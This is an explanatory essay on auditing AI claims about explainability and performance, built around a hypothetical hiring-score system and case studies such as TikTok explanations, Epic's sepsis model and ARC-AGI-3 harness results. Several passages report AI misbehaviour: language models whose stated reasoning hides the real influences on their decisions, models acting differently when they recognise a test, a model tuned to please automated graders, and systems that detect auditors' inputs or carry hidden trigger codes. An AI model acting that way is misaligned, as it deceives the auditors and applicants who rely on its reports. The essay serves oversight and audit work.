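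For the scoring system, an auditor could run a small user study. The auditor would show a rejection letter to people who resemble the applicants and ask them questions with known answers, such as which change would have taken this applicant over the cut-off. A second group would answer without the letter, to measure how many people guess correctly. Asking readers whether the letter was clear gives weaker evidence, because people can feel sure they understand it and be wrong.

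Suppose 172 of 200 readers answer correctly. That is 86%, with a 95% interval from about 81% to 90%. The study would therefore support a claim that at least 80% of such readers understand the letter, but it would not support the claim for other kinds of reader. For example, a study of university students would be poor evidence about warehouse applicants who are still learning the language.

### Three explanations of one rejection

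Whether a stated reason is true is a question about the system, and neither documents nor readers can answer it. Suppose Maria applies for a warehouse job. She has one year of experience, a career break and no forklift licence. The system gives her 50 points, and the cut-off is 60. Rerunning her application with different details gives these scores:

| | With a forklift licence | Without a licence |
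|---|---|---|
| No career break | 70 | 64 |
| Career break | 62 | 50 |

A KPMG article in Compact suggests two methods, SHAP and LIME, for exploring how an opaque model reaches its results. Both are about a decade old. SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. In this example, it compares Maria with a reference applicant who has a licence and no career break, and divides the 20-point difference in their scores between those two factors. Removing the licence lowers the score by 6 points if it happens first (70 to 64) and by 12 if it happens after the career break is added (62 to 50), so SHAP assigns it the average, 9 points. Adding the career break lowers the score by 8 or 14 points, an average of 11.

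LIME, from 2016, makes many altered copies of an application and scores them. It then fits a simple formula in which each factor adds a fixed number of points. Copies more like the original count more in the fit. If the formula is fitted only to Maria's application and the two copies with one change each, a licence is worth 12 points and an unbroken career is worth 14. If all four versions count equally, a licence is worth 9 points and an unbroken career 11.

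Maria's letter might instead give a counterfactual explanation, as the fictional SmartLoan-App does: "With a forklift licence, you would have reached the cut-off." The table confirms this, because her score would have been 62.

These explanations differ even though nobody has made a mistake. SHAP and LIME rank the career break first, while the letter mentions only the licence. Maria would also have passed without the career break, so the company had two true counterfactuals to choose from. It may have chosen the licence because Maria can get one, and it may also have wanted to avoid mentioning career breaks, which can be a proxy for sex. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, draws a related distinction between a valid counterfactual, which identifies a realistic change that would justify a different answer, and a faithful explanation, which cites facts that support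 the answer actually given. "You would have passed with a licence" is a valid counterfactual, but "We rejected you because you have no licence" omits the career break, which lowered Maria's score more.

The results also depend on settings that an applicant never sees. If the company compares Maria with someone who has a licence and a career break, SHAP attributes the whole 12-point gap to the licence and nothing to the break. The software usually averages over many reference applicants, but somebody still chooses them. LIME's results depend on how far the copies differ from the original. If the system adds 15 points once an applicant has three years of experience, copies that change Maria's experience by a few months would show no effect, while copies that change it by several years would show a large one.

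A dishonest developer can also manipulate the explanations. Both methods feed the system artificial applications, some with odd combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of experience. Researchers showed in 2020 that a system can recognise such inputs and apply a harmless rule to them while applying a discriminatory rule to real people, so that the explanation describes the harmless rule.

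An auditor can recalculate a system's SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and confirm that the company used the settings it published. This checks only that the calculation was done as described. The auditor needs an experiment to support the claim that the values show why the system rejected a particular person.

### Changing the factor that the explanation names

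The experiment, usually called a faithfulness test, treats an explanation as a prediction. If a missing licence caused the rejection, adding a licence should change the result. For the scoring company's letters, an auditor might proceed as follows:

1. Fix the version of the system and draw a sample of rejected applicants, including some from each employer.
2. Turn each letter into a prediction, such as "with a licence, this applicant scores at least 60", and record it before running anything.
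3. Change only that factor, wherever it appears in the application, and keep the rest realistic.
4. Run the original and the changed application. If the scores vary between runs, repeat both and compare how often each passes.
5. Make a control change that should not matter, such as rewording a sentence about hobbies. If that also changes the result, the system may simply be unstable.
6. Change factors that the letter does not mention, such as the career break, to look for omissions.

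Steps 2 to 4 test whether the stated reason mattered. Only step 6 can show that something else mattered more, and it covers only the factors the auditor thinks of.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment for language models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short program and gave the wrong range for the numbers one function returns. The researchers suspected that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. The error appeared in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

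An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2, so price is not much of an obstacle for an auditor. A bigger obstacle is that an edit can change more than the auditor intended. Adding a licence to a CV, for example, might also make it longer or suggest an older applicant, so the auditor cannot tell which change mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace the experiments. They gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions, although all three had helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to hide something. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely linked them as cause and effect. An auditor who can rerun the system should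 therefore do so, and use these tools for ideas about what to change.

### TikTok's explanation for accounts that never commented

An auditor can sometimes refute an explanation without access to the system. TikTok used to tell users why it had recommended a video. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) collected these explanations with automated accounts whose every action they controlled. Some accounts only watched videos, while others liked videos, shared them or followed their creators, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). Mousavi and colleagues then compared each explanation with the account's actions and with the data attached to the video.

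TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. Other reasons were too general to be useful. For example, every explanation included the video's popularity in the user's country.

The 34% comes from one example account, so it is not TikTok's overall error rate. It is still strong evidence, because the explanation made a false claim about the account. An auditor who had only inspected TikTok's documents, or asked users whether they understood the explanation, would have missed the problem. The study does not show why TikTok recommended those videos. To find out, an auditor would have to compare accounts with the same history except for a single action, such as one comment.

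Such tests can go wrong in ways that a test of the scoring system would not. Mosnar and colleagues spent roughly nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits and found that the results often held only for a short time. Choosing a different measure could produce completely different findings. Data they requested from TikTok suggested that its recommender sometimes ignored their automated accounts' likes and follows. An auditor who saw no effect from a like might wrongly conclude that likes do not affect recommendations. The finding about comments does not have this weakness, because there was no comment for TikTok to ignore.

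Nobody can now check whether TikTok corrected the error, because the explanations had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as a chain of thought. An auditor can't assume that this text is a full record of how the model reached its answer, because the text is also an output of the model and may leave out information the model used.

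The most relevant experiment for the scoring system is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked seven models to decide whether to interview candidates for a software job, using 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. For each factor, such as the candidate's sex, they made two versions of a CV that were meant to differ only in that factor, and compared the decisions. When the decision changed, another model checked whether the reasoning had cited the factor. The researchers reported a hidden influence if decisions changed significantly more often in one direction than the other and no more than 30% of the responses in those cases cited the factor.

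The candidate's sex had a hidden influence in five of the seven models, always in favour of women. Names or affiliations associated with Black candidates also had a hidden influence in five models, again in the candidates' favour. Most effects were three to five percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description included no language requirement.

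A loan application from the same study shows how convincing the stated reasons can be. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion, but neither response cited religion. One response called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, while the other said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and reported none of the 40 open ones as hidden. The editing is probably the method's weakest part. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors, mostly because the edits also changed something else, and some flawed edits may have remained. The study covered only one occupation, so the direction of the effects may differ for warehouse jobs.

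Other researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model acknowledges the hint in cases where it changes the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises work from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Even these rates may have been an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned influential cues significantly more often than other models did.

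Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer will leave out most of the reasoning in any case. Either way, an auditor who reads only the letters to applicants will see less than one who also reads the model's private reasoning.

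The rates also depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses.

The problem persists in more recent models. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the information given to GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some edits changed the models' decisions substantially but did not appear in the reasons they gave. Those reasons included changed numbers more often than changes to the surrounding text, perhaps because text changes are harder to name.

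A model may not use the reasoning it writes, even when that reasoning mentions the right facts. An auditor can test this by changing one written step and letting the model continue. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this test with a more direct one. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, invented facts to look up in a chain of two to six steps. The final answer changed as they had predicted in 88.2% of cases when they edited the text of a step, and in 76.9% when they replaced the model's internal activity at that step without changing the text. They conclude that text editing gives an upper bound on how much the model relies on a step, perhaps because the model rereads the altered text and follows it. In a smaller model, the result of the direct test fell from 68% with two steps to 30% with six. These were artificial puzzles, so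 the figures may not apply to hiring.

An auditor can therefore use a model's stated reasoning much as they would use an engineer's answer in an interview. If the model writes that a career break makes Maria unreliable, the auditor has a strong reason to test career breaks. If no chain of thought mentions sex, that is weak evidence that sex had no influence. The scoring company's letters are weaker evidence still if one model calculates the score and a language model writes the reason afterwards. Unless the company tells the language model what drove the score, it can only guess. The reason it gives may be true of the CV, such as that Maria has no licence, and still not explain the rejection.

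### Transparency claims that an auditor can support now

The word "explainable" has the same defect as "fair", and the remedy is again a narrower claim. For version 3.1 of the scoring system, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Reasonable assurance now? |
|---|---|---|
| The notice lists every input that the system uses | Inspection of the code and data fields | Yes |
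| At least 80% of applicants can tell from the letter what would have changed the result | A user study with a representative sample | Yes, if the questions and the 80% are justified |
| The change named in the letter would have taken the applicant over the cut-off | Rerunning changed applications | Yes |
| Changing the name or pronouns on a CV does not move the score by more than one point | Paired applications | Yes, within a stated margin of error |
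| The letter gives the main reason for the rejection | SHAP, LIME and experiments | Only if the criteria define "main reason" and the settings |
| The letter leaves out nothing important | Experiments on every factor anyone can think of | No |
| The language model's stated reasoning shows how it decided | Its chain of thought and experiments | No |

An auditor could not give even limited assurance on the last two claims, because the hiring experiments already give good reason to doubt them. The company would do better to replace both with a list of the factors it has tested and the effect of each on the score. An auditor could rerun those tests, and Maria could see from the list that her career break had lowered her score more than the missing licence had.

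## How can an auditor test a claim about performance?

The company also calls its scoring system accurate. Accuracy is easier to express as a number than fairness or explainability, but the number depends on what counts as a correct answer, which cases the company tested and how it set up the system. Methods for testing such claims are most mature for classifiers, which sort cases into categories, when someone can establish the correct category. They are much less settled for language models that a vendor advertises as good at a whole kind of work.

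### A classifier with known right answers

Part of the scoring system reads each CV and reports whether the applicant has a forklift licence. Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 applicants to show their licences, and 100 of them have one. A confusion matrix compares the system's answers with the right ones:

| | System reports a licence | System reports no licence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant has a licence | 70 | 30 |
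| Applicant has no licence | 20 | 880 |

The system is correct for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so the company can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But a program that always answered "no licence" would be correct 90% of the time. The system misses 30% of the people who have a licence, and 22% of the licences it reports do not exist. An employer needs both figures, and the accuracy figure does not show either.

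The results also depend on a threshold. The system calculates a probability for each CV and reports a licence if the probability is above, say, 50%. If the company lowered the threshold to 20%, the system might miss only ten of the 100 licensed applicants instead of 30, but wrongly report a licence for 90 applicants who don't have one. Accuracy would fall to 90%. The auditor should test the threshold that employers actually use, and ask whether the company chose it before or after seeing the test results.

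Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a licence than to a randomly chosen person without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only the ranking, so if the company halved every probability, AUROC would stay the same but the probabilities would be wrong. The auditor therefore also checks calibration. Of the CVs that the system gives an 80% probability, for example, about 80% should belong to people with a licence.

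Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are cases set aside during training. This can reveal that the model has memorised its training cases, but the held-out cases come from the same employers and period. External validation uses cases from somewhere else. At another employer, perhaps only 2% of applicants have a licence. Even if the system made each kind of mistake at the same rate there, only about 39% of the licences it reported would be real, although its accuracy would rise to 97%.

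### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on patients at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan test found 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external tests.

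*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could do well in a test by relying on the doctor's suspicion.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic's own figures for the second version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time independent testing supported the developer. Epic gave the researchers those figures in an online meeting, so an auditor would want to see the underlying study. More than 100 organisations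 were still using the first version in August 2025.

The results at the four sites show how much a good AUROC can leave out.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

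At these thresholds, roughly three-quarters or more of the warnings were false. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a warning in Oregon was more likely to be right, partly because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. If an auditor counted them as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. Both figures are defensible, but readers need to know which one the report gives.

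The researchers also had to decide what counts as one prediction. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and in the table a visit counts as a success if any score reached the threshold before sepsis began. When the researchers instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

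Testing is also difficult because a warning can influence the outcome it predicts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and a warning may prompt them to order both. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect unlikely.

The scoring system could have the same problem if managers who see a high score rate the new worker more generously. The auditor could ask employers to hide the scores from managers. To learn something about rejected applicants, employers could also interview a random 200 of those who scored below 60, again without showing anyone the scores. The interviews would provide some evidence of how these applicants would have performed, though much weaker evidence than a year's work.

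### From "accurate at legal work" to a score

Suppose the company adds an assistant that answers employers' questions about employment law. It advertises the assistant as "accurate at legal work" because it scored 92% on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. The auditor has to consider construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The company, or whoever wrote the benchmark, made several choices in reducing "legal work" to a score of 92%, and any of them could have been wrong.

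| Step | Choice | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer short questions from law exams | Employers describe confusing situations and leave out important facts |
| Test items | 500 questions from past exams | Few concern employment law, and the model may have seen them during training |
| Scoring | Another model compares each answer with the official one | The grader accepts wrong answers that sound confident |
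| Score | The average over all questions | The assistant gets only 60% of the questions on dismissal right |

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found at least one weakness in almost all of them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

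The review found that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. It later gives 47.8% as the share of all benchmarks with contested definitions, but the correct share is about 37%. Another 22% gave no definition, so roughly 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed one. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops in 2024 and covers academic benchmarks, so it may not describe the tests that vendors use now.

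A benchmark can also measure skills other than the one it is named for. About a fifth of those in the review required a set output format, so a model could answer a legal question correctly and still lose marks for a misplaced bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately. A benchmark can also be too narrow. The American mathematics exam AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score on it does not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

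*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same skill, and discriminant validity if it agrees less well with tests of different skills. An auditor with results for 30 models could compare their ranking on the legal benchmark with their rankings on other legal tests and on a mathematics test. If the legal benchmark matched the mathematics test as closely as it matched the other legal tests, it would probably be measuring general ability and so be weak evidence about legal work in particular.

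The auditor could avoid much of this for the assistant by sampling questions employers have actually asked. The claim would become narrower, perhaps "correctly answers 90% of employers' questions about UK employment law", but the test would measure something employers care about.

### Leaked questions and automated graders

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. The risk is higher when a benchmark reuses old material, and 43% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues included data from earlier benchmarks. A vendor may not know whether its model was trained on the test questions, because training data can include copies of them from many websites.

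An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, although a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. Without access, the auditor can write new questions and compare the scores. Suppose the assistant gets 92% on the published questions and 78% on 200 new ones. Leakage might explain the difference, but the new questions might also be harder. The auditor could give both sets to employment lawyers, and if they do equally well on both, leakage becomes the more likely explanation.

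Grading is another source of error. Exact matching was used at least in part by 81% of the benchmarks. It works for a number or a multiple-choice answer but rejects a correct legal answer worded differently from the reference answer. People can grade free text, but slowly, so 17% of the benchmarks used a language model to grade at least some of it.

An auditor can test a grader much like a classifier. Let *s* be the share of correct answers that the grader passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

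> true accuracy = (pass rate − f)/(s − f)

If the grader passes 98% of the correct answers (*s*) and half of the wrong ones (*f*), a pass rate of 92% corresponds to a true accuracy of 87.5%. The assistant would be wrong about one question in eight, but the grader would fail only one answer in 12 or 13. To estimate *s* and *f*, the auditor could have lawyers grade a random sample of answers without seeing the grader's decisions. But a sample of 300 would contain only about 38 wrong answers, so the estimate of *f* would be rough.

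The auditor also has to repeat this check for each system, because models differ in how well their output persuades a grader. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is a commentator's impression, but if it is right, a grader that worked well on an older model could rate this one too highly.

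### One model, two scores

Even with good questions and a reliable grader, the result depends on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system must discover the rules and the goal. The system scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers.

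ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed. The results differ greatly:

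| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the last from ARC Prize's results as quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but it fairly points out that its own products don't work this way.

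The score also depends on the reasoning setting. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the highest setting. An auditor who had tested only with reasoning off and at the highest setting would have wrongly expected the "low" score to fall between the two.

An auditor asked to attest to GPT-6.2 Astra's score should first ask what readers will use it for. An employer comparing models from several developers under equal conditions needs the 70.3%, while one who will use the model with its developer's memory features will find the 100% more useful. Both figures are correct, but "scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3" omits the setup, which could change a reader's decision, so the claim could be a misstatement. The best opinion would probably cover both figures and describe both setups. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%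 with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% could also mislead readers, because the improvement came partly from the harness and not only from the newer model.

Repeating a test can also change the result. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, the same five averaged 86%.

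An average over single tries cannot show whether an assistant always fails on the same questions or fails at random. Suppose two legal assistants each answer 97% of questions correctly. The first always fails on the same 3% of questions, while the second has a 3% chance of failing on any question. If the auditor asks every question four times, the first gets 97% of them right all four times and the second only about 89%. The company could warn employers about the topics on which the first assistant fails. It could not warn them about the second assistant's errors, because those could occur on any question, although asking the same question again might expose one.

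Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail at everyday work. The drop from about 97% to 86% is more informative because it comes from the same models and the same questions.

The figure the auditor should attest to depends on the claim. Single-try accuracy is enough to support the claim that "employers usually get a correct answer". If the company promises that two employers who ask the same question will both get the right answer, the auditor has to test consistency. The most flattering figure a company could report is the share of questions its assistant got right at least once in four tries. The five best models in the study scored 100% on that measure, but an employer who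 asks once may still get a wrong answer.

### Agents

Suppose the company also offers a recruiting agent that reads applications, emails candidates and books interviews. Its performance depends on its tools, such as a calendar, and on what the employer permits it to do with them. EY lists poorly defined subjects among the obstacles to useful AI assessments. Agents are an obvious example, because an opinion on "the agent" could refer to many combinations of tools and permissions.

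Tools can change how an agent solves a task. In a further test by ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs that planned routes, predicted patrols and checked those predictions against what happened. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Likewise, testing the recruiting agent with access to an employer's full staff directory provides little evidence of how it would perform for an employer who withholds the directory.

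The auditor would run the agent in a copy of an employer's email and calendar, restore the copy to the same state before each task, and then inspect what had changed, because the agent's own report that it booked an interview is not enough. Suppose the agent books the right interview in 184 of 200 tasks, but in six of those it also emails a candidate's medical note to the wrong manager. It completes 92% of tasks, but only 89% without a breach. The auditor should report both rates and list the six breaches separately.

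Permissions can improve one of these figures while worsening another. If a recruiter must approve every email, the agent may complete fewer tasks on time but also leak less data and do less damage. An auditor who looked only at completion rates would then favour letting it send emails without approval. According to SemiAnalysis figures quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from tasks in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

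Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so if an agent behaves well in an obviously simulated office, that is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in ordinary use.

### What a performance report has to specify

Another auditor should be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. For the legal assistant, a sufficient statement might read:

> From 12 to 16 October 2026, we tested version 2.4 of the assistant with the settings and document search that employers receive. We drew 614 questions at random from those that UK employers asked in September, and left out 14 about foreign law. We asked each of the remaining 600 four times, in separate conversations. A grading model compared the answers with reference answers written by two employment lawyers, who also checked 300 of its decisions and disagreed with nine. The assistant answered correctly in 91% of tries,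 and all four times on 82% of questions.

The full report would add the margins of error, the results by topic, the version of the grading model and the exact instructions to both models. For an agent, it would list the tools, the permissions, the starting state of the test environment, any limits on time or spending, and every time a person intervened. For a classifier, it would give the threshold, the confusion matrix and the source of the correct answers. Medicine has a reporting guideline for prediction models, TRIPOD+AI, which Wong and colleagues followed in their sepsis study.

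Publishing test questions makes a test easier to repeat, but the questions may then end up in the next model's training data. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. An auditor could do the same and let a second auditor see the private questions under a confidentiality agreement. The second auditor may still be unable to rerun the test if the vendor has withdrawn version 2.4. The first auditor should therefore keep all 2,400 answers so that someone else can at least grade them again.

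## Who is competent and independent enough to do the work?

A proper test of the legal assistant needs lawyers to write the reference answers, someone who knows how grading models go wrong, and someone who can turn the results into an opinion for employers. Few people can do all of this. Even a team with all these skills needs access to the system, and it must be willing to report a bad result about the company that pays it.

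### Accountants and technical evaluators

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers manipulate them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Desai adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Machine-learning researchers and accountants are likely to make different mistakes. A researcher might design excellent paired tests for the scoring system but run them on a file of applications supplied by the company without checking that the file was complete. An accountant would probably compare the file with employers' own records, but might count ten runs of each of 30 CVs as 300 independent tests.

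General standards deal with this by letting the auditor assemble a team. ISAE 3000 requires the partner in charge to be trained in assurance and to know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. Experts can supply the rest. Before relying on an expert's work, the auditor must:

- evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity
- understand the expert's field well enough to direct and judge the work
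- agree with the expert on its nature, scope and objectives
- evaluate whether the finished work is adequate for the engagement.

Relying on an expert works well when the expert is an actuary. A pension fund's auditor may be unable to rebuild the actuary's model, but knows that the actuary has passed exams and belongs to a professional body that can expel members. The auditor can also compare the actuary's assumptions with published mortality tables and with those of other funds.

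An auditor who hires someone to attack the scoring system has much less basis for judging that person's competence, because anyone can call themselves a red-teamer. If the expert reports that every attack failed, the auditor has to judge whether the attacks were good enough and went on for long enough. An auditor who cannot judge that is passing on the expert's opinion under the audit firm's name. The report would still comply with ISAE 3000 on paper, because the file would contain the expert's CV, a signed scope and a note that the work was adequate.

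The auditor could ask a second expert to repeat part of the work without seeing the first expert's results. That would expose carelessness, but not a weakness in methods that both experts learned from the same papers.

A technical firm could also lead the engagement, because ISAE 3000 does not reserve the work for accountants. But anyone who uses the standard must follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. A laboratory with 15 researchers would have to build a system for checking for conflicts of interest, reviewing files and keeping evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting and consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise. Even in a consortium, someone must understand the whole engagement well enough to sign the opinion.

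### The UK's choice of professional registration

The UK Government estimates that the country's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies and about 12,500 employees, though specialist third-party firms are a fairly small part of it. Firms report trouble finding staff who know machine learning as well as law, governance and standards. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but their quality is hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues any of them.

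The government considered three ways to raise quality. It could support the certification or registration of individual professionals, certify particular processes such as a bias audit, or have UKAS accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals.

The government's main objection to certifying processes was that good practice is not yet settled. It was also concerned about cost. Certifying a security product under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the expense. AI assurance firms also combine processes differently for each client, so a certificate for one process might be little evidence of the quality of the whole job. The government thought the firms' services varied too widely to accredit them all against one set of requirements.

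Registration depends on training courses and qualifications, but nobody has yet established which combination of skills an AI auditor needs. The government therefore considered it premature to set up a regulated profession. It planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies that, in its first year, would write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework, and map the information auditors need from their clients. A register could follow, perhaps beginning with AI auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

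The UK's choice to register individual experts is a fairly direct answer to the problem of judging their expertise. An accountant who needs someone to test a scoring system by attacking it could look for a registered person with the right specialism, much as a pension auditor looks for a qualified actuary. But a register does little about how the experts' employers behave, and a well-qualified tester can still work for a firm that allows three days for a job that needs three weeks.

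*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for moving faster on the companies that build the most advanced models. It proposes a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialisms, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems. Those organisations might gain from such a programme, but they would also be subject to the inspections.

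The UK's caution makes sense for a market with hundreds of small firms and many kinds of service. An inspector that oversees audits of only a handful of very large clients needs fewer general rules, because it can read the files of each audit. For the scoring system, inspection might be more useful than a register, because an inspector can see whether the auditor questioned the expert's report or merely filed it.

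### Documents, queries and inside access

Even a competent auditor can draw only the conclusions that the available evidence supports. Suppose the company claims that its scoring system does not use applicants' age. The next table shows what an auditor could conclude about that claim with each of three kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
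| Documents only | The company forbids the use of age, and a manager approved version 3.1 under that rule | Whether version 3.1 follows the rule |
| Queries: the auditor submits applications and sees the scores | Changing the date of birth on 300 varied applications did not change their scores | Whether employers run the same version, and whether other details reveal age |
| Inside access: code, model, training data, logs and staff | No date of birth reaches the model, employers run the tested version, and graduation year is an input that can stand in for age | Exactly how the model combines its inputs |

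Querying a system gives stronger evidence of its behaviour than reading documents about it, and for some claims queries are all an auditor needs. But queries are poor at finding rare or hidden rules. If a developer had arranged for any CV containing a certain eight-digit code to get the top score, the auditor would have 100 million codes to try. Someone reading the code that prepares applications for the model might find the rule in an afternoon. If the developer had trained the rule into the model instead, even access to the model's internals might not reveal it, though the training data could.

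The company can also recognise the auditor's account and treat its queries differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An auditor with inside access can compare the tested version with the one on the live servers.

Inside access also lets an auditor see what the company left out. For example, the company may have run 12 bias tests and given the auditor only the best four results. The auditor could find the other eight through test logs and interviews with engineers, but not by querying the system.

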